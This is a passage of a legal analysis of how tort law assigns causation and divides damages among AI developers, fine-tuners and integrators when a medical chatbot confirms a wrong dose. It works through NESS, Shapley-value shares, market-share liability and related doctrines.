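English courts have an alternative to the but-for test, called material contribution to damage. As Mishcon de Reya summarize it, the principle applies where several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient. The claimant then has to show only that a party's conduct "materially contributed to the damage". Judges have used the principle mainly for industrial disease and clinical negligence, but the UK Supreme Court recently endorsed it more generally. The final statement by Lavy and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce discusses it, unlike the earlier draft, and the taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why it could not apply to AI.

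Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, adds the condition that the damage would not have occurred without the wrongdoers' collective action. He also distinguishes material contribution from "material increase in risk", under which a claimant need only show that the defendant made the injury more likely. That rule is for cases where science cannot establish what caused the injury. Material contribution suits the second variant better, because there is no doubt about how the overdose happened.

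The developer's flaw seems to meet the conditions. It was not necessary, because the fine-tuner's flaw duplicated it, and it was not sufficient by itself, because a dose check would have stopped it. But the integrator's omission was necessary, so a judge might decide that a patient who already has one but-for defendant does not need an exception. That would be a poor reason to excuse two careless firms, especially if the integrator cannot pay. However, Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports that the taskforce sees no particular difficulty in applying the but-for test to AI in general, so the taskforce's statement gives little support for using the exception widely.

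*What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other run by an AI system. Both negligently discharge equal amounts into a river, and together they push pollution over a threshold. If neither amount would have crossed the threshold alone, each plant is already a but-for cause, so the example does not need the new principle. A better example would have three plants, any two of which discharge enough to cross the threshold, because then no single discharge would be necessary or sufficient.

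Wright and Puppe object to "material contribution" as a test because it restates the question without explaining how a judge should decide whether a firm contributed. NESS could supply that explanation. Under NESS, a firm contributes if its conduct is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. The word "material" would then serve only to exclude contributions too small to matter.

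### Remote and trivial contributors

The NESS test counts many people as causes whom nobody would sue, such as the company that made the developer's chips and whoever connected the clinic to the internet. The but-for test also counts them as causes of the overdose, so this is no reason to prefer it to NESS. Under either test, other rules excuse them, chiefly the requirements that the defendant was careless and the harm was foreseeable. For this reason, Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates causation, legal responsibility and the final division of liability.

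The two tests differ in breadth only when a harm has more causes than were needed to produce it. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, warns that the Restatement's "causal set" idea lets courts find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause of the harm nor sufficient to produce it. The three-model chatbot is such a case, and finding causation there seems right, but it is harder to defend when the defendant's contribution is smaller.

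Suppose a model needed at least 2,000 documents containing the wrong dose to learn the error, and one supplier gave the developer 2,000 while another gave it 1,000. The larger supplier's documents were both necessary and sufficient, and the smaller supplier's seem to have made no difference. Wright would still count the smaller supplier as a cause, because its 1,000 documents are needed to complete a sufficient set when the larger supplier's contribution is described only as "at least 1,000". Puppe would not, because the larger supplier's documents were enough on their own.

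On Wright's view, thousands of people whose writing ended up in the training data could be causes of one bad answer. He relies on section 36 of the Restatement, a separate rule, to excuse trivial contributors. That should protect them from paying damages, though perhaps not from the cost of being sued. Puppe's narrower version of the test avoids much of this problem. It still counts the developer and the fine-tuner as causes in the overdose case, because either one's flaw was large enough by itself to complete the set.

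### Sufficiency and pre-emption

Applying the NESS test requires knowing which conditions were together sufficient for the harm. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, argue that the test therefore assumes a deterministic world, in which the same conditions always produce the same result. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question. If the developer's flaw produces the wrong dose eight times in ten, the flaw, the question and the missing check are not together sufficient for an overdose.

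This problem is less serious for software than for a disease such as cancer. A chatbot's answers vary largely because a program picks random numbers while composing them, and including those numbers in the set of conditions leaves little randomness in the outcome. For processes that really are partly random, Puppe would count any condition that raised the probability of the harm. Wright rejects this because it would treat every risk as a cause. Both point out that the but-for test needs similar knowledge, since saying what a sound model would have answered requires some account of how such models behave.

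A harder problem is pre-emption, in which one process causes a harm before another process, already under way or waiting, can do so. In Wright and Puppe's example, someone drinks a lethal poison that has no antidote, but an attacker beheads her with an axe before it takes effect, so the poison does not kill her.

A version of the overdose case has the same structure. Suppose the chatbot queries the fine-tuned model first, and queries the developer's unmodified model only if it gets no answer. The fine-tuned model confirms 50 milligrams because of the fine-tuner's mistake. The backup would have made the same error, but it never runs. Under the but-for test, the fine-tuner's mistake is not a cause of the overdose, which is clearly wrong. If "sufficient" in the NESS test means only that the harm was bound to follow, the developer counts as a cause because of a backup model that never ran, which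 is also wrong.

Wright answers that every step of the process must actually have taken place. For the backup to cause an overdose, it would have had to receive the question, and it did not. Fumerton and Kress suspect that this is circular, because the test explains causation by relying on a special, causal kind of sufficiency. Wright disagrees, since on his account the laws of nature determine which steps belong in the set. The objection is serious against NESS as a definition of causation, but weaker against its use in court. A judge could learn what she needs to know from a log showing that the backup never ran, whatever philosophers decide about the definition.

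### Shares from the Shapley value

Under the NESS test, all three firms in the second variant are causes, but the test does not determine how much each should pay. Neither does the Restatement's section 27. Sebok notes in *Damages* that it left the matter to a later volume on remedies, which makes simultaneous wrongdoers liable for "all or part of the damages".

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is one way to derive shares from causation alone. The calculation adds the three failures one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, it charges the whole loss to the firm whose failure completes the harm.

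| Order in which the failures are added | Firm that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Developer, fine-tuner, integrator | Integrator |
| Developer, integrator, fine-tuner | Integrator |
| Fine-tuner, developer, integrator | Integrator |
| Fine-tuner, integrator, developer | Integrator |
| Integrator, developer, fine-tuner | Developer |
| Integrator, fine-tuner, developer | Fine-tuner |

The integrator completes the harm in four of the six orders, so it pays 2/3 of the loss, or about $666,667. The developer and the fine-tuner each complete it in one order, so each pays 1/6, or about $166,667.

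The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders. Let v(S) be the harm that a group S would have caused alone. For each group containing a given firm, the formula takes v(S) minus the harm the group would have caused without that firm, and multiplies the difference by (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!, where s is the size of the group and n the number of parties. The firm's share is the sum of these products. The developer makes a difference only to its pair with the integrator, so its share is 1! × 1!/3! = 1/6. The integrator makes a difference to its pair with the developer (1/6), its pair with the fine-tuner (1/6) and the group of all three (2! × 0!/3! = 1/3), so its share is 2/3.

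In the first variant, all four failures were necessary, so whichever comes last completes the harm. Each party comes last in 6 of the 24 possible orders. Each party's Shapley value is therefore one quarter of the total, or $250,000.

Two economists, Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey, brought this method to tort law. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) works out the mathematics, and *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies the method to legal doctrine. Dehez and Ferey justify it by three requirements that only the Shapley value meets: the shares must add up to the loss, parties that contribute equally must pay equally, and a party's share must depend only on what its own participation adds. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) makes a similar case for using it among firms that fix prices together, and also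 requires that the shares not depend on the currency or units of measurement.

Ferey and Dehez concentrate on successive injuries, where one wrongdoer harms the victim and another makes the harm worse. Suppose the overdose did $600,000 of damage and a hospital's careless treatment of it then added $400,000. If, for simplicity, we treat the firms behind the overdose as one party, they pay the initial $600,000 and half of the added $400,000, for a total of $800,000, and the hospital pays $200,000. The hospital owes nothing for the initial $600,000 because that harm came before its treatment, while the firms share the later harm because without the overdose there would have been nothing to treat. If a third wrongdoer had added more damage, all three would have split that addition equally.

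A judge can replace the equal splits with weights for misconduct. Ferey and Dehez show that, for successive injuries, the weighted formula matches the Restatement's recommendation to divide the loss first by causation, as far as possible, and then by responsibility. In the first variant, none of the loss can be divided by causation, so the formula returns the weights, and a jury's fault percentages used as weights would come out unchanged.

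The method is harder to defend in the second variant. Ferey and Dehez note that their findings would differ for overdetermined harms, meaning harms with more causes than they needed. They hold that no party should pay more than the damage its participation added. The developer's flaw added nothing because the fine-tuner's was enough, and vice versa. By that standard, both should pay nothing and the integrator should pay everything, as under the but-for test. Charging the developer and fine-tuner 1/6 each requires abandoning this limit.

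Weighting by fault can also give a more careless party a smaller share. In the weighted formula, a more careless party is more likely to come last in the order. If every failure is necessary, coming last increases a party's share. In the second variant, a developer or fine-tuner that comes last bears no responsibility for that order, because its flaw only duplicates one already there. Suppose the weights are 50 for the fine-tuner, 30 for the integrator and 10 for the developer. The developer bears responsibility only if the order is integrator, developer, fine-tuner, which has a probability of 50/90 × 10/40, or 13.9 percent. The fine-tuner bears responsibility only if the order is integrator, fine-tuner, developer, which has a probability of 10/90 × 50/80, or 6.9 percent. The fine-tuner's share is therefore half the developer's, even though it is five times as much at fault.

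### Shares from the degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2018) measure something simpler, namely how close a party's conduct came to being decisive. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so N is 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6.

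In the second variant, the integrator's omission was decisive as things stood, so its degree is 1/(0 + 1) = 1. The developer's flaw would have become decisive after one change, the fine-tuner doing its work well, so the developer's degree is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The fine-tuner's is also 1/2. The degrees add up to 2, so dividing each by 2 gives shares of 50 percent for the integrator and 25 percent for each of the others, or $500,000, $250,000 and $250,000. In the first variant, all four degrees are 1, so each party's share is one quarter, the same as under the Shapley value.

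The scaling is an addition to Chockler and Halpern's theory, which was not designed to divide damages. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, the degree of responsibility a party should have expected given what it knew or ought to have known. Suppose a careful developer would have expected sound fine-tuning and a 20 percent chance that an integrator would omit the dose check. The developer's flaw would be decisive in those 20 percent of cases and harmless in the rest, so the developer's degree of blame is 0.2. This comes closer to how negligence law treats foreseeability, but a court would need some basis for the 20 percent figure.

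The gap between the Shapley value and the scaled degrees grows as more upstream firms make the same mistake. In the table's scenario, the integrator omitted the check, and any one of the upstream flaws would have been enough.

| Flawed upstream firms | Integrator, Shapley | Each upstream firm, Shapley | Integrator, scaled degree | Each upstream firm, scaled degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
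| 2 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.9% | 50% | 5% |

Under the Shapley value, ten careless upstream firms together bear about 9 percent of the loss. The integrator pays far more than it would have with one careless supplier, which is hard to defend because its own conduct is the same. The scaled degrees keep the upstream group's share at half, which seems fairer, though nothing in the theory explains why half is right.

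Some evidence suggests that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility resembles ordinary judgment. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged members of a group playing a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted those judgments better than a simple counterfactual model or one based only on how far off each player's count was. But a player's miscount is very different from a firm's decision about safety testing, and a rule that matches people's intuitions can still be unfair.

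### Whether causation comes in degrees

One objection to both methods is that causation may not come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern assign degrees to responsibility but treat causation as all-or-nothing. Wright and Puppe, following Mill, see no scientific basis for ranking the conditions in a sufficient set by causal importance. The missing dose check did not cause two-thirds of the overdose in the way that one of three people might carry two-thirds of a load.

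Defenders can reply that the shares measure how replaceable each failure was and need not measure an amount of causation. Ferey and Dehez offer the Shapley value as a fair compromise rather than a discovery about nature. This is a good reply, but it gives up the main attraction of causal shares, which was that they seemed to avoid arguments about fairness. Once fairness is the standard, it is natural to ask how careless each firm was and how easily it could have done better, and neither formula accounts for these factors without extra information.

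The formulas can also give the wrong shares if a court applies them before the NESS test. In the pre-emption example, the developer's backup model never ran, but its flaw would have been enough to cause the harm if the fine-tuner had been careful. A Shapley value based only on which failures would have been enough gives the developer a 1/6 share for that flaw. Applying NESS first removes the backup from the calculation and leaves the integrator and the fine-tuner with half each.

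The Shapley value is therefore best suited to successive injuries, where each stage of the harm has its own dollar figure. For a single overdose with duplicate causes, a court would do better to use NESS to decide which firms are liable and relative fault to divide the loss among them.

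## Market-share liability and other rules for an unidentified source

In the third variant of the overdose case, no log records which of three developers' models answered the nurse. Billing totals show only that Developer A's model answered 50 percent of the chatbot's queries that month, Developer B's 30 percent and Developer C's 20 percent. Suppose that all three developers were careless about false premises and, for the moment, that nobody else is liable.

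The chance that A's model gave the answer is 50 percent, just short of "more likely than not", and the chances for B and C are lower. The patient therefore loses against all three, although one of their models certainly gave the answer.

### Two hunters and two hundred drug companies

American courts first relaxed this rule for small groups of wrongdoers. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a Supreme Court of California case, two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Both hunters had been careless, and each could have escaped liability by blaming the other, so the court shifted the burden of proof to them. Each was liable for the whole injury unless he could show that he had not fired the shot.

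Lawyers call this alternative liability. Under it, the patient could collect the full $1,000,000 from C, whose model had a one-in-five chance of being the source.

The drug DES presented the same problem on a much larger scale. From 1947 to 1971, doctors prescribed this synthetic estrogen to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later, when pharmacies had lost their records and mothers had forgotten what the pills looked like. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued eleven of the roughly 200 companies that made the drug. The Supreme Court of California would not apply alternative liability unchanged, because the company that made her mother's pills might not be among the defendants.

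Instead, the court adapted an idea from a law student, Naomi Sheiner. It used a company's share of all DES sold to prevent miscarriage to estimate the chance that the company had supplied the pills. If the plaintiff sued companies that together held a "substantial share" of that market, each would pay its own share of her damages unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born. Sheiner had suggested a threshold of 75 to 80 percent of the market, but the court declined to set a number.

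In the overdose case, market-share liability charges A $500,000, B $300,000 and C $200,000. Two of the three pay for an injury they did not cause, and the third pays too little. The court's defense of this result depends on there being many cases. If the chatbot caused 100 such overdoses and the models were equally risky, A's model would have caused about 50 of them. A would pay half of every award, or $50 million in total, which is roughly what it would have owed if records had shown which model caused each overdose.

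Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it was much more likely than not to have had nothing to do with the injury. That is true of B and C. The majority's answer is persuasive for a drug that harmed hundreds or thousands of people, but much less so for a single overdose, where the errors cannot even out.

### Other states' versions

In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, set the rule for about 500 pending DES cases. Litigants in California had spent years trying to measure local markets, so the court used each company's share of the national market. But that share might differ greatly from the company's share of the harm in New York. The court therefore gave up the claim that payments would match the injuries each company had caused there. It based each company's liability on the risk the company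 had created for the public at large.

On that theory, a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy could not avoid liability by proving that it had not supplied a particular plaintiff. If a court applied the rule to the chatbot, C would owe $200,000 even if it proved that its servers were down that morning. Judge Mollen, who dissented on this point, would have released companies that could prove they were not the source and made the remaining ones jointly liable.

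New York's rule could also make some companies pay twice. A company with a recognizable pill would pay in full when a mother remembered it, and its market share when a mother could not remember which pill she took. An AI developer that kept excellent records would face the same risk under this rule.

Liability is several only under both states' rules, so the patient would recover $700,000 if B had gone out of business. The Washington Supreme Court presumed that the defendants had equal shares adding up to 100 percent, let each prove a smaller one, and increased the shares of those that could not. If only C could prove its 20 percent, A and B would split the other 80 percent, and B would pay $400,000 instead of $300,000. This favors companies that can document their sales. The New York Court of Appeals considered Washington's approach and declined to follow it. Wisconsin's court left the division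 to the jury, which would decide how much risk each company had created for the plaintiff and could treat market share as one piece of evidence.

### Interchangeable products and unequal risks

Most courts have not followed California. Missouri's highest court rejected market-share liability in 1984, and Iowa's did so in 1986, saying that the legislature should make such a change. According to Geistfeld, "a strong plurality of courts" have refused because they think the doctrine departs too far from the principle of causation. Some large states did adopt it. McGuire's *Market-Share Liability After Hymowitz and Conley* estimated that about 70 million Americans lived in states that recognized it after Florida joined California and New York in 1990. But *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*, a survey by Reed Smith, a firm that defends manufacturers, lists only one new decision against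 the firm's side, in a 2015 New Hampshire case about a gasoline additive.

Even courts that accept market-share liability usually require the products to be "fungible", or interchangeable. Rostron (2004) found in *Beyond Market Share Liability* that courts had applied it to only five products besides DES: mineral spirits, a gasoline additive, a childhood vaccine, blood-clotting proteins and asbestos brake pads.

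Rostron points out that judges use "fungible" in three senses. It can mean that buyers can use one company's product in place of another's, that people cannot tell the products apart, or that the products are equally dangerous. Interchangeable uses and similar appearance only help explain why a victim cannot name the maker. Dividing liability by market share is justified only when the products are equally dangerous, because otherwise a company's share of sales does not match its share of the harm. DES met that condition because every company used essentially the same formula.

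The three models in the overdose case may not be equally dangerous. Suppose tests show that A's model confirms a wrong dose in 1 percent of such questions, B's in 2 percent and C's in 5 percent. Multiplying each developer's share of queries by its model's error rate gives its contribution to the risk.

| Developer | Share of queries | Error rate | Share × error rate | Risk-weighted share | Payment |
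|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 24% | about $238,000 |
| B | 30% | 2% | 0.6% | 29% | about $286,000 |
| C | 20% | 5% | 1.0% | 48% | about $476,000 |

Compared with plain market shares, risk-weighted shares cut A's bill by more than half and more than double C's. Still, no one's share of the risk exceeds 50 percent, so no one is liable under the ordinary test. If C's error rate were 6 percent instead of 5, its share of the risk would be 52 percent. A court willing to decide on statistics alone would then order C to pay the whole $1,000,000 rather than nothing. Under risk-weighted shares, the same change would raise C's bill only from about $476,000 to $522,000, so small measurement errors matter much less under a proportional rule.

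Rostron calls the general approach "proportional share liability" and treats market share as one kind of evidence among several. He suggests dividing liability for shootings with untraceable guns in proportion to the injuries that investigators have traced to each manufacturer. A similar method could work for the chatbot. Suppose logs from the following month survive and show 21 wrong doses, of which 5 came from A's model, 6 from B's and 10 from C's. Those counts produce the same shares as the table without anyone having to measure traffic or error rates. But the models and the division of queries among them would have to be the same in both months.

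A developer that did nothing wrong should not be liable, regardless of the data. Rostron accepts that proportional liability fails when only one or a few manufacturers' products have the defect. In the overdose case, reasonable care might not be able to reduce the error rate below 1 percent, in which case A would owe nothing. B and C should not cover A's share either, because there is a 24 percent chance that a careful developer's model gave the answer. The patient would then recover about $762,000.

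### Asbestos in English law

English courts dealt with unidentified sources mainly in asbestos cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Scientists could not establish whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that each employer was liable because it had materially increased the risk.

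*Barker v Corus* (2006) limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, which left victims without full compensation whenever a former employer was insolvent. Parliament reversed that result for mesothelioma within three months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, a victim can recover full damages from any responsible employer, which can then claim contributions from the others. *Barker* still applies to other diseases that fall within the exception.

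The third variant differs from *Fairchild* because every employer there had exposed the worker to asbestos, whereas only one model answered the nurse. Lord Hoffmann made this distinction in *Fairchild* when he discussed DES, observing that a drug from one shop does not become more dangerous because another shop also sells it. On that reasoning, A's flawed model did not increase the risk from an answer that C's model gave.

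The patient could reply that each flawed model increased her risk until the chatbot sent her question to one of them. This argument has some force because all three models were connected to the same chatbot and any of them might have received the question. But to accept it, a court would have to widen an exception that English judges have deliberately kept narrow.

### Why market shares cannot divide a loss between layers

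Market shares can be used to divide liability among the three developers because exactly one of their models answered, so their chances of being the source add up to 100 percent. The integrator's missing dose check contributed to the overdose whichever model answered, so the integrator is not a fourth possible source. It also sells a different product from the developers, so they have no common market in which to compare shares.

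A court would therefore have to divide the loss in two steps. Suppose a jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the integrator and 40 percent to the developer of whichever model answered. The court then uses market shares to divide only the developers' $400,000, so A pays $200,000, B $120,000 and C $80,000. With the risk-weighted shares, they pay about $95,000, $114,000 and $190,000.

The integrator's presence also weakens the argument for using market shares at all. Courts created the DES rules for victims who otherwise had nobody to sue, whereas this patient can prove her case against the integrator. Where joint and several liability applies, she can collect the whole award from the integrator. She needs market-share liability only if the integrator cannot pay or state law limits her to the integrator's own share.

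The integrator might then try to use market shares to claim contributions from the developers. Its claim would be weaker than the patient's because it chose not to keep the logs, and the Supreme Court of California stressed that Sindell was not to blame for the missing evidence.

### Which market a court would measure

For the overdose, the natural market is the chatbot's own queries, since each model's share of them determines the chance that it answered the nurse. A court would still have to decide which queries to count. The 50, 30 and 20 percent figures cover every question the staff asked. If the software sent most questions about doses to B, B's model might have answered 80 percent of those. If the models had equal error rates, B would then be liable for all the damages even under the ordinary test. In the DES cases, California similarly counted only sales of the drug for preventing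 miscarriage.

Revenue is easier to find in company accounts, but it would distort the shares. Suppose C charges four times as much per query as A and B. It would have 50 percent of the revenue, although it answered only 20 percent of the questions. C would therefore pay the most, even if it charged more because its model was more reliable.

Downloads are a worse measure. A developer that releases a model's weights may know how many people downloaded them, but one copy might answer millions of patients' questions while another is never used. People can also make further copies without telling the developer.

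Using a national market would fit New York's theory that companies should pay for the risk they create for the public. But a developer with most of that market might never have supplied this chatbot, and making that developer pay for the overdose would be very hard to defend.

### The case for market shares in AI

The law professor Anat Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that market-share liability suits AI because a few very large companies sell similar systems. She also expects some harms, such as those from AI-assisted gene editing, to appear only after years, when victims may no longer be able to find the source. In her view, the prospect of this liability would encourage companies to keep track of their products. Other scholars have proposed the doctrine for accidents involving self-driving cars and for what they call cyber nuisance.

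Lior is right that concentration helps, because suing three developers is much easier than suing 200 drug companies, and three may well make up a substantial share of the market. The similarity of the models is a weaker argument. Models built by similar methods may be hard to tell apart by their answers, but one can still make five times as many dosage errors as another. A court that took the fungibility requirement seriously would probably refuse to treat them like DES.

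Lior also argues on moral grounds that companies that learn from one another's experience and follow the same safety standards are all partly responsible when a flawed product reaches the market. The Supreme Court of California rejected a very similar argument when Sindell claimed that the drug companies had acted together. It said that manufacturers commonly rely on each other's methods, and that liability on this basis would make almost any manufacturer answerable for its whole industry. Market-share liability is easier to defend as an estimate of how much harm each company caused.

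The closest AI equivalent to DES may be a single open-weight model that several hosting companies run. *Write This Down* (Page, 2019) makes a similar suggestion about 3D printing, where several manufacturers may sell products printed from identical blueprints. Copies of the model are equally risky, at least if the hosts have not altered them. But if the flaw is in the weights, the victim already knows who trained the model. Only the host is unidentified, and it may not have been careless. Victims may therefore have the least need for market-share liability with the AI products that best meet its fungibility requirement.

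Page also thinks legislatures should enact the doctrine by statute, because many courts in the DES cases declined to adopt it without one. A statute for AI could avoid some of the fungibility problems by adopting risk-weighted shares and specifying which queries count.

### Treating several firms as one enterprise

In *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), blasting caps had injured thirteen children in twelve separate accidents, and the explosions had often destroyed the evidence of who made the caps. The defendants were six companies that made up almost the entire American industry, and their trade association. According to the Supreme Court of California, the federal court thought the companies might have jointly controlled the risk because they followed a common safety standard and had left some safety work to the association. If the children could show that one of the six had made the caps, each company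 would have to prove that it was not the source.

The California court refused to extend this "enterprise liability" to DES. About 200 companies made the drug, and they had not delegated safety work in a comparable way. A handful of AI developers that relied on a shared body to test their models would more closely resemble the blasting-cap companies. But making them liable for one another's errors because they shared testing would discourage them from cooperating on safety.

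Benny Chan's *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2021) defines the enterprise by supply chain rather than by industry. Chan would treat the manufacturer of a clinical AI system, the hospital and the physician as a common enterprise that is strictly liable to the patient, who would not have to work out which of them had failed. If the enterprise included every developer that supplied the chatbot, the patient would not have to identify the model either.

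This would help the patient considerably, but the members would still have to divide the damages among themselves. The theory also fits a hospital that chose and bought a diagnostic system better than it fits firms that do not know of each other, such as the speech-to-text and sepsis companies in Hopkins and colleagues' example. Such firms are part of the same causal chain, but they are hardly engaged in a common enterprise.

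### Superfund and compensation pools

Hilbert suggests three other models for AI supply chains. One is Superfund, the American program for cleaning up hazardous waste. He describes it as making each contributor liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. In practice, Superfund is often harsher, because when contamination is indivisible, courts generally hold each responsible party liable for the entire cleanup unless it proves a reasonable basis for dividing the cost.

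The proof can be fairly rough. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's calculation of the share of liability for two railroads that had leased part of a contaminated site to a chemical distributor. The judge multiplied the railroads' share of the land (19 percent), the share of the distributor's operating period covered by their lease (45 percent) and the share of the contamination that came from chemicals spilled on their land (about two-thirds). The result was about 6 percent, which he raised to 9 percent to allow for error.

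A similar rule for AI would make A, B and C each liable for the full $1,000,000 unless they produced the query totals and error rates needed to divide it. If that information were missing, the developers would bear the loss, which falls on the patient under ordinary causation rules. That seems reasonable for error rates, which developers can measure, but less so for query records that only the integrator could have kept.

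Hilbert's other two models are compensation pools. The American vaccine program uses an excise tax on every dose to pay for injuries, and it presumes that the vaccine caused some of them. About 60 percent of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators pay into a shared insurance system, so the money available after an accident does not depend on one operator's finances.

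A pool would solve the patient's problem in the third variant, because she would not need to identify a model. Suppose medical chatbots answered 2 billion questions a year and caused $100 million in compensable harm. A levy of five cents per question would cover it. If every developer paid the levy, each would bear the losses in proportion to its queries, which is market-share liability collected in advance. The levy would do little to encourage safety unless its rate varied with measured error, because a flat rate would charge the same for an accurate model as for an error-prone one.

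The main difficulty with a compensation pool is deciding which injuries qualify. Vaccines have a fairly short list of recognized side effects, but medical chatbots can contribute to overdoses, missed diagnoses and delayed treatment, any of which might have happened without the chatbot. A pool limited to clearly defined events, such as an overdose that followed a recorded wrong answer, would be easier to run than one for AI harm in general. Hilbert presents pools as an addition to fault-based liability, which would still be needed for harms the pools don't cover.

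### Harms visible only in statistics

In all the cases so far, the victim knows that a careless party injured her but cannot say which one. Sometimes the developer is known, but it is unclear which people it injured. Suppose 10,000 patients follow a chatbot's advice about a blood thinner. Without the chatbot, 100 would have suffered serious bleeding, but 160 do. The chatbot caused about 60 of those injuries, but no test can show which 60.

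For any one patient, the chance that the chatbot caused the bleeding is 60 in 160, or 37.5 percent. If all 160 sue separately, they all lose, and the developer pays nothing for the 60 injuries the chatbot caused. If 220 patients had suffered bleeding, the chance would be 120 in 220, or about 55 percent. Every patient could then recover full damages, and the developer would pay for 100 injuries it did not cause.

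Paying each patient in proportion to the probability that the chatbot caused the injury avoids both errors. If each injury cost $100,000, the 160 patients would receive $37,500 each, for a total of $6 million, which is the cost of 60 injuries. The developer would pay the right amount, although some of the money would go to patients the chatbot did not hurt. Rostron noted in 2004 that courts had not yet accepted proportional liability for cases of this kind, though some allow it when a doctor's carelessness reduces a patient's chance of recovery.

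Such proof is more practical in aggregate litigation, in which a court decides many people's claims together. A single patient could rarely afford to study 10,000 others, and her own medical record would not show the pattern. In a class action, the main American form of aggregate litigation, lawyers can spread the cost of that evidence over all the claims.

Members of a class action must have enough in common for one trial to resolve the central issues. A single flaw may explain all the injuries when one model replaces the judgment of hundreds of doctors, but if that model gives each patient different advice, a defendant can argue that every conversation needs its own trial. That argument would probably be weaker against a claim that the developer failed to test the model for bleeding risks than against a claim that particular answers were misleading, because the developer's testing was the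 same for every patient.

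## Putting the loss first on the model developer

A patient who cannot tell which firm's flaw hurt her would benefit most from a rule that decides in advance which firm must pay her. Many lawyers and legislators would choose the developer. In the milder version, the developer pays the patient first and then recovers what it can from the fine-tuner, the integrator and the clinic. In the stricter version, the developer bears the final loss, even if it was careful.

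### Why start with the developer

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. In one of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, Tsalidis argues that developers of the most powerful models are best placed to prevent harm because they have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results. According to the bill's findings, these developers also routinely use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can barely test the model.

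Courts once gave similar reasons for making ordinary manufacturers pay. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how American judges came to hold a bottler liable for an exploding bottle without proof of carelessness. The bottler could test its bottles, track failures, and insure itself or raise its prices slightly, while a customer could hardly prove what had gone wrong inside the factory.

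Suppose a flaw in a base model causes $30 million of injuries a year, and the model answers 3 billion questions in that time. The developer could cover the injuries by charging one cent more per question.

A single fix by the developer can also protect every product built on the model. Suppose 200 medical products use the base model from the overdose case. Adding a dose check to each, at $20,000 per product, would cost $4 million. If the developer could train its model to question implausible doses for $1 million, that would be cheaper, and it would protect patients whose integrator never thought of a dose check. With only 20 products, the checks would cost $400,000, less than the developer's fix. The case for starting with the developer gets stronger as more businesses build on the same few models.

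### Component suppliers in American law

If a court treats the clinic's chatbot as a product, the base model inside it is a component. Under Section 5 of the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a component supplier is liable for harm caused by a defect in the component itself. It is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. A supplier that sells a sound component and does not substantially participate in the integration is generally not liable.

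The overdose patient would rely on the first situation and argue that a model is defective if it confirms false premises. The developer could reply that agreeing with users is harmless in a tool for writing fiction and became dangerous only at the clinic. That reply seems weak, because confirming a false statement of fact is a fault in almost any use. Even so, product liability is known for being strict but may help her less than expected. Her complaint is about the model's design, and Sharkey notes that most courts judge designs by weighing their risks against their benefits, a test that resembles negligence.

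The second situation depends on how closely the two firms worked together. According to the restatement's official comments, giving technical advice about a component is not enough by itself to make its supplier liable. A developer that only sells API access would probably not be liable, but one whose engineers helped build the chatbot might be.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI heavily, died by suicide. Character.AI's founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company. Google said that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed the app or any component of it. In May 2025 the judge allowed the product liability claims against Google to proceed because Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its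 models into the app. A judge at that stage assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling shows that a model supplier can face such a claim, but it does not establish how much involvement makes the supplier liable.

Sharkey would extend developers' duties further, relying on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). In that case, a manufacturer sold turbines without asbestos, and others later added asbestos parts. The US Supreme Court held that the turbine maker could still have a duty to warn, partly because it was often better placed to do so than the parts maker. Sharkey suggests that a developer might similarly have to warn or build safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning its image generator on child sexual abuse material.

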